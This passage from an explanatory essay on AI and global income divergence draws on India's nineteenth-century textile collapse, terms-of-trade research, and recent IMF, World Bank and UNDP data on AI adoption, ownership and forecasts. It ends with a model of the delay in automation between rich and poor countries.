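A superstar country profits by selling AI to everyone, but a country trying to outgrow the rest of the world, as in Davidson's scenario, has to turn customers away. Poor countries would fall behind in both cases, and in Davidson's scenario much of the rich world would too.

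### Indian cloth and British machines

The historical part of the 2021 paper covers the Industrial Revolution inside rich countries and the rise of East Asia, but not the gap that opened between countries in the nineteenth century. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that life in British cities got worse for many people before it got better, and that the improvement owed much to public health measures, schools, unions and labour laws. They also argue that industrial technology mostly raised the productivity of unskilled workers, which AI may not do.

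Those remedies required a government at least partly accountable to the people who were losing. Indian spinners and weavers had no such government, and their history is the closest match to the mechanism that Korinek and Stiglitz describe. According to *Deindustrialization in 18th and 19th century India* (Clingingsmith and Williamson, 2008), India was a major textile exporter in the early eighteenth century, but by the middle of the nineteenth it had lost all of its export market and much of its home market, mainly to Britain.

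*Globalization and the Great Divergence* (Williamson, 2008) gives figures from this joint research. In 1800, India's net textile exports equalled 6 or 7 per cent of its home market. By 1833, it was importing 5 per cent of the textiles it used, and by 1877 between 58 and 65 per cent. Rough estimates by the historian Paul Bairoch put India's share of world manufacturing at about a quarter in 1750, less than a tenth in 1860 and less than 3 per cent in 1880. In one part of Bihar, the share of people who depended on industry fell from over 21 per cent around 1810 to under 9 per cent in 1901. Most of the jobs lost there were in cotton spinning, which women did part-time at home.

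British factories cannot account for all of India's losses in textiles, because India was losing export markets before those factories became important. Williamson blames the earlier losses, from about 1760 to 1810, on expensive food. The Mughal empire had broken up into warring states, and droughts became more common, striking in 18 per cent of years between 1650 and 1774 but 40 per cent between 1785 and 1825. Grain prices rose, workers living near subsistence needed higher money wages, and Indian cloth became less competitive. Wages relative to textile prices roughly tripled between 1765 and 1810. They more than tripled again by 1850, mainly because British machines were making cloth cheaper, and only this second period closely resembles what Korinek and Stiglitz expect from AI.

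Indian nationalists blamed British rule. Jawaharlal Nehru argued that the colonial government had refused to protect Indian industry with tariffs or help it develop, and the economic historian R. C. Dutt made a similar case. Parliament had itself shut Indian cottons out of the English market between 1701 and 1722. Williamson agrees that Britain imposed free trade on India but gives more weight to harvests, politics within India and falling world prices.

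Williamson's comparison with other countries does not settle the dispute. The Ottoman Empire was not a colony, yet imports rose from 3 per cent of its textile market in the 1820s to at least 62 per cent in the 1870s. However, an 1838 treaty with Britain had limited its tariffs. In independent Mexico, imports rose only from 25 to 40 per cent of the market, which suggests that tariffs could help, though Williamson also thinks Mexico faced weaker pressure from world prices. A tariff might have saved part of India's home market, but it would have made cloth more expensive for Indian buyers and could not have saved India's exports.

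It is also unclear whether India as a whole became poorer. Williamson estimates that average income grew by about 30 per cent between 1800 and 1920 (the Maddison figures show a smaller rise up to 1913), and everyone who bought cloth benefited from lower prices. The people who had made cloth were harmed, and if manufacturing would have led to further growth, India lost that growth too.

### Export prices moved the other way

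In the Korinek and Stiglitz models, poor countries lose because their exports become cheaper. For most of the nineteenth century, the opposite happened. Factories made manufactured goods cheap, while their demand for cotton, metals and other raw materials kept the prices of those materials up. Cheaper transport also raised the prices that exporters received and lowered the prices that importers paid. In another 2008 paper with the same main title, Williamson found that poor countries' terms of trade improved until between 1860 and 1913, depending on the country.

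Williamson put the average improvement in the periphery's terms of trade at almost two and a half times between the late 1790s and the late 1850s. Francis (2014), in *The Periphery's Terms of Trade in the Nineteenth Century*, found that Williamson's graph used a series for Latin America by mistake. The correct series rises by 75 per cent between the 1800s and the 1860s. Francis thinks even this is too low, because most of the data come from prices in Britain and the United States, which miss much of the benefit of cheaper transport. For Canada, a series based on such prices shows no trend before 1913, while one based on Canadian prices rises by 1 per cent a year.

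This criticism also affects the Indian case. Williamson found that India's terms of trade improved by only 15 per cent between 1800 and 1870. He was puzzled that such a small change had done so much harm to industry, which was one reason he emphasised drought and political collapse. Francis argues that the improvement would probably be much larger if measured with Indian prices. If so, the harm after 1800 is less puzzling, and British competition may explain more of the decline than Williamson allowed. The criticism does not affect the evidence on grain prices before 1800.

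China was an exception. Its terms of trade fell by four-fifths between 1796 and 1821, as the opium it imported became more expensive. The prices of its silk and tea exports also fell sharply over the century. This looks more like the outcome Korinek and Stiglitz fear, but labour-saving machines were not the main cause.

Better export prices did not close the gap, and Williamson argues that they helped to widen it by drawing workers and capital out of manufacturing and into raw materials, where productivity grew more slowly and prices were less stable. His evidence for the effect on growth comes from after 1870, and he infers that the effect also held earlier, when the boom was larger. If he is right, a country can lose its industry while its terms of trade are improving. In India, for example, cheaper cloth hurt the country as an exporter but improved its terms of trade once it was buying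 British cloth. The nineteenth-century evidence therefore supports the worry about losing manufacturing much better than it supports the prediction about prices.

AI could repeat the earlier pattern if it mainly replaced skilled workers, which the IMF paper mentions as an alternative case. Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge that automation is reaching skilled work such as radiology, but in their model they treat skills as part of the capital that gains.

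### What they propose

Korinek and Stiglitz first propose changing the kind of technology that firms develop. Low interest rates and taxes that favour capital over labour encourage rich countries to automate too much, and a company that has paid to develop a labour-saving machine can then sell it cheaply around the world. Rich countries could remove these incentives. Poor countries, which mostly adopt technology instead of inventing it, could favour methods that use more labour and adapt them to local conditions. For example, AI advice on soil, crops and weather could help small farmers if governments paid to tailor it to each region.

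Korinek and Stiglitz would also tax monopoly profits and land, since such taxes do little to discourage useful activity. Poor countries struggle to collect taxes, but digital platforms now record transactions that once went unrecorded, such as taxi fares. Internationally, Korinek and Stiglitz want a minimum tax on multinational companies and a formula for dividing their profits among the countries where they operate. Poor countries could set up a joint competition authority, because many of them have economies smaller than the companies they would regulate. These countries should also be able to use inventions freely before patents expire in rich countries. That may help less with AI than with medicines, since a company can keep an algorithm secret without a patent.

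Compensating the losers is much harder between countries than within one, as Alonso and colleagues also noted, because no institution can tax the winning countries and pay the losing ones. *Technological Progress, Artificial Intelligence, and Inclusive Growth* (Korinek, Schindler and Stiglitz, 2021) describes existing transfers across borders as "voluntary and limited". The international proposals are meant to work around this, but most need the consent of the countries that would lose money. Korinek and Stiglitz observe that governments share in the profits their technology companies earn abroad, and that when Europe investigated Google, the United States accused it of being anti-American. Poor countries can choose their own technology, schools and infrastructure without anyone's permission, but they would have to pay for them from the export income that AI could reduce.

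## Are the gains from AI going mainly to rich countries so far?

Alonso and colleagues, like Korinek and Stiglitz, built their models before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so they had to guess who would use AI and for what. Economists now have some data. Rich countries use AI more than poor ones do, and their lead is much larger in ownership of the companies and computers behind it. It is harder to tell whether AI has already changed relative incomes, because most of the figures cited are forecasts.

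### Two reports with opposite aims

In December 2025 the UN Development Programme (UNDP) published *The Next Great Divergence*, which concentrates on Asia and the Pacific and looks for ways to stop inequality between countries from growing. In January 2026 the White House Council of Economic Advisers published *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*. It cites Pomeranz and asks whether AI will cause a second divergence, but its goal is "American AI dominance", and it describes a programme of deregulation, new infrastructure and technology exports to achieve this.

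The White House economists compare countries by AI investment, performance and adoption, and note that many of these measures double every few months. The measures show which countries are building AI, but not how much richer it is making them. The American plan to export the technology would let other countries use it, so the plan is closer to Korinek and Stiglitz's account of a superstar country than to Davidson's scenario, in which the leader keeps its technology to itself.

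In a January 2026 article about its report, UNDP describes gaps in countries' capability to use AI and in their vulnerability to it. About a quarter of people in Asia and the Pacific are offline, and fewer than one in five rural residents can do a basic spreadsheet calculation. In South Asia, women are up to 40 per cent less likely than men to own a smartphone. But six economies in the region together have more than 3,000 newly funded AI firms, and China accounts for nearly 70 per cent of the world's AI patents.

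UNDP's evidence on vulnerability mostly compares groups of workers. In one sample, 4.7 per cent of women's jobs were highly exposed to automation, compared with 2.4 per cent of men's. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations has fallen by about 5 per cent in recent years. Neither figure shows that poor countries have more to lose than rich ones. UNDP's point about data centres is more relevant, because a country with a fragile, fossil-fuelled power system could host foreign companies' computers and get the pollution but little of the income.

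UNDP's history is less reliable. UNDP quotes the view that there was "almost no income gap" between regions in 1800, but the Maddison Project estimates that British income was more than three times Chinese income that year. This makes the precedent more relevant to AI, which is also arriving in a world of very unequal incomes.

### Who uses AI and who owns it

*Global AI Adoption in 2025* (Microsoft, 2026) estimates that 24.7 per cent of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1 per cent in the Global South. Microsoft based these estimates on anonymised data from its own products, adjusted for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices. The North's rate is less than twice the South's, a small gap compared with the difference in incomes. But the measure counts a person who occasionally asks a chatbot a question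 the same as a programmer who works with AI all day.

In an IMF working paper, Fan and Nguyen (2026) estimated the labour cost that AI saved in each occupation, using five waves of data on how people in different countries used Anthropic's models between January 2025 and February 2026. They also built an index of how concentrated the savings are. The index is close to 1 in developing economies, where a small group of professionals generates almost all of the savings, and between 0.4 and 0.5 in high-income ones, where the savings are spread over more occupations.

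These data cover only one company's models, so they miss everyone who uses a rival's chatbot. The index also measures savings by labour cost, so an hour saved by a badly paid nurse counts for little, however many more patients she sees. It is therefore better evidence of who saves money on labour than of who benefits from AI.

Ownership of AI computing power is far more concentrated than use of AI. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and Heim compiled data on 500 large AI systems and found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the total computing power and China 15 per cent, leaving about a tenth for the rest of the world. A factory in 1800 needed its steam engine on site, but a firm in Nairobi can rent a computer in Virginia. The location of computing power therefore affects who earns the profits and who can cut off access more than it affects who can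 use AI.

Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, similarly said in October 2026 that the AI boom is increasingly shaping countries' economic fortunes, while its benefits are concentrating in a small group (Patel, 2026, *AI boom fuelling global growth but widening economic divide, IMF warns*).

### Capital flows and outsourcing

In the IMF model, better robots draw savings out of the poor region. In *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*, Proenca (2026) similarly expects that if AI becomes powerful enough to drive growth by itself, capital will flow "uphill", from poor countries to rich ones, just as exporting becomes harder. He advises poor countries to do everything they can to help their own firms acquire AI-driven machines, because whoever owns the machines will receive most of the income.

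Buying them would require borrowing, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Six takes on AI and global development*, worries that loans will become more expensive. If AI investment pushes up interest rates worldwide, governments in poor countries will have to pay more on their debts, and those already close to default may be unable to. This could happen before AI replaces any workers in those countries. Tadepalli doesn't estimate the size of this effect, and he admits that he finds international macroeconomics difficult. But public debt is already high across much of the developing world and leaves little money for AI industrial policy, according to the Center for Global Development (2026) in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*.

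AI competes most directly with poor countries' exports in outsourcing. India and the Philippines earn money from call centres and back-office work, and AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* places such services at a later stage of development than farming and factories. Tadepalli thinks growth through outsourcing is finished, but also that it was always overrated, because India's success did not mean other countries could copy it.

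There is little evidence of harm so far. *What will AI do to global inequality* mentions scattered evidence on jobs in Indian call centres, but not enough to establish a national decline. Steady export revenue would not rule out the loss of thousands of jobs, because a call centre that serves the same number of customers with half the staff can keep its foreign contracts.

### What the forecasts say

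Björkegren's essay *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that growth from AI will reach poor countries. Managers, technicians and other skilled knowledge workers make up 41 per cent of the workforce in high-income countries but less than 10 per cent in low- and middle-income ones. Current AI still needs a good deal of human guidance, so firms in rich countries are adding it to existing skilled jobs. Poor countries have far fewer of these. Many of their shops, farms and clinics also keep no digital records for an AI system to use. Björkegren, Lagakos and VanVuren take up the same question in the working paper *Will AI Growth Reach the Developing World?* (2026).

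The argument depends on AI continuing to need skilled users. If AI could do a whole job unaided, a shopkeeper with little schooling could get a marketing strategy just by asking. Björkegren thinks experts would still have to supervise such systems, and that the returns might be low anyway. Assigning millions of data scientists to small farms would not raise harvests much, because other things limit what farms produce. But he notes that very cheap AI could be worth using on problems that nobody would have paid a person to solve.

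*AI and the Global Productivity Divide*, an OECD paper by Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues (2025), likewise finds that poorer countries risk gaining less from AI because they have few knowledge-intensive services. For *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), Cerutti and colleagues at the IMF estimated how exposed each group of countries is to AI, how well prepared it is, and how easily it can get the data and technology. They used these estimates in a model of the world economy, which they describe in a column for RIETI, a Japanese research institute. They found that AI could boost growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries. Better preparation and access would reduce the difference but probably not remove it.

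Both groups gain in this forecast, as they do in the long run in the simplest version of the IMF's 2020 model. In that model, the difference in their gains came from cheap labour, whereas Cerutti and colleagues emphasise the kinds of work people do and how ready each country is for AI.

Trade could spread some of the gains, because countries that are slow to adopt AI would still benefit from cheaper imports. *AI Meets Trade* estimates that AI will add between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points to annual growth in income per head in the OECD and G20 economies over the next decade. A country at the top of this range would pull away from one at the bottom by about 0.85 per cent a year, or 9 per cent over the decade. That is about two-thirds of the rate at which British income pulled away from Chinese income between 1820 and 1950, but that divergence lasted 130 years. The estimates leave out nearly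 all of the world's poorest countries, where Björkegren's argument applies most strongly.

### The case for a narrower gap

The World Bank is more hopeful. Its chief economist, Indermit Gill, said that AI "has thrown developing economies a lifeline", according to IANS's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies by accelerating growth* (2026). The bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) provides the figures behind this optimism.

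| Share of existing jobs | Low- and middle-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| At risk of automation by generative AI | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| AI could make workers more productive | 16.2% | 18.7% |

The share of jobs at risk from AI is more than three times as large in rich countries as in poor ones, but the share that AI could improve is only slightly larger. If the risk to jobs were the only concern, poor countries would be in the better position.

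Economists usually get figures like these by scoring occupations on how much of the work AI could do, then counting how many people hold each job. Demombynes, Langbein and Weber did this in *The Exposure of Workers to Artificial Intelligence in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, using labour surveys from 25 countries with a combined population of 3.5 billion. The method measures only what AI could do, and people with the same job title may do very different work in different countries. A chatbot can do much less for an accounts clerk who works on paper than for one who works on a screen.

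Low exposure to automation is also not clearly an advantage. Firms usually automate tasks to cut costs, and in the IMF model the rich region gains more because it automates more. On that reasoning, the 14.2 per cent partly measures how much richer the rich countries could become. The Bank's comparison is good evidence that workers in poor countries face less disruption at home, but it does not show that their countries will catch up. Prices could still help those countries, because the IMF model implies that their exports will become relatively more valuable if AI mostly replaces skilled workers.

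The Bank bases its practical case on what it calls "small AI", meaning cheap tools that work through text messages, voice calls and basic phones. These tools can give farmers better weather forecasts and help clinics screen more patients, even in a country without a data centre. Their potential is large where experts are scarce. Björkegren notes that Kenya has two doctors for every 10,000 people, compared with 37 in the United States.

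Poor countries also have a choice of suppliers. Companies, most of them Chinese, now publish capable models that anyone can download and adapt. Sebastian Raschka reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in November 2026, led an independent ranking of such models in December. Free models limit the monopoly profits that a superstar country could collect, though users still need a computer powerful enough to run them.

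Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which teachers led classes using the company's Gemini tutor for eight weeks. Mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, more than pupils there typically gain in a year. The strongest pupils improved most, so the tool could narrow the gap between countries while widening it within classrooms. UNDP says this kind of guidance from teachers was missing from One Laptop per Child, a programme that delivered computers to schools without training teachers to use them.

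The Bank also says that gaining from AI depends on reliable electricity, internet access, data systems, skills and strong institutions, which many developing countries lack (Roy, 2026, *AI could help developing countries reduce inequality*). Development economists call a country's ability to use foreign technology its absorptive capacity, and Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026), in *Technology and Economic Development*, include it in their model of how countries behind the frontier adopt new techniques. Meeting these conditions is largely what it means to be a richer country. If the Bank is right that AI needs them, the countries that could gain most from AI are also the least able to use it.

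Other obstacles may remain even where the power and internet work. Rethink Priorities' *What do increasing AI capabilities mean for global health and development* considers disease, heat, poor soils and governments that serve a small elite. AI might help develop a malaria drug or a hardier seed, but it is less obvious how it would lead an elite to give up power.

### Why use is not income

The Great Divergence is a reason for caution about adoption figures. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2013), by the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, studies how 25 technologies spread over the past two centuries. It separates how long each technology took to reach a country from how intensively people there eventually used it. On a graph of use over time, later arrival shifts the curve to the right, and less intensive use makes it level off lower.

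After 1820, the delay between new technologies reaching rich countries and reaching poor ones shrank, but the gap in how intensively they were used grew. A poor country might have had telephones soon after they were invented but still have had very few per person decades later. Comin and Mestieri calculated that these changes together account for 80 per cent of the divergence in income between rich and poor countries since 1820. In the 2018 version of the paper, they attribute much of the nineteenth-century divergence to delays in arrival and the twentieth-century divergence to intensity of use.

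The 80 per cent figure is a model estimate, and cause and effect are hard to separate because people who are poor for other reasons also buy fewer telephones. Still, the finding shows why AI's rapid spread is weak evidence that incomes will converge, since telephones, cars and computers also spread worldwide without incomes converging.

Delay alone could matter more with AI than it did in the past. Proenca explains why in an August 2026 post for Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. He compares countries to cyclists a fixed number of seconds apart. When the leader starts downhill and speeds up, the distance between them grows even though the delay does not. In the Coefficient Giving technical note behind the post, a firm automates a task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a person. The cost of the machine is

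ω × κ × e^(−λt)

where ω is how expensive machines are in that country, κ is how hard the task is to automate, λ is how fast machine costs fall, and t is time in years. Setting this equal to c, the cost of human labour for the same work, gives the date of automation. Subtracting the rich country's date from the poor country's gives the delay:

delay = (1/λ) × ln[(ω poor / ω rich) × (c rich / c poor)]

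The difficulty of the task cancels out, so every task is automated the same number of years later in the poor country. Suppose machines cost 50 per cent more to install there, human labour costs half as much for the same work, and λ is 0.2, so that machine costs fall by about 18 per cent a year. The delay is then about five and a half years. If income in the rich country grows by 2 per cent a year, that delay corresponds to an income gap of about 11 per cent. At 10 per cent growth, the gap is 69 per cent.

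The relevant labour cost is the wage divided by the worker's productivity. If workers in a poor country earn a tenth as much as those in a rich one but also produce a tenth as much, their labour is no cheaper for the firm and doesn't delay automation. Low wages alone are therefore a poorer guide to the delay than they seem. The calculation also assumes that the poor country eventually automates everything the rich one does, but Comin and Mestieri found that this had not happened with earlier technologies.

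Today's data mostly measure how quickly AI is arriving. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026) fits growth curves to the adoption of several technologies and finds that language models have the shortest delay and the fastest growth. But a curve fitted to the first few years gives little information about where adoption will level off. The same study finds that the supply of data and tools for AI in a language is only weakly related to its speakers' income, literacy or internet speed. If so, better schools and faster internet will not automatically bring good AI in local languages.

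A low share of AI users in Microsoft's data could mean either that people are starting late or that most of them will never use AI much. Fan and Nguyen's index comes closer to measuring how intensively people use AI, since it shows how few occupations in poor countries get much value from it. But their records cover little more than a year, which is too short to tell a slow start from a lasting difference.
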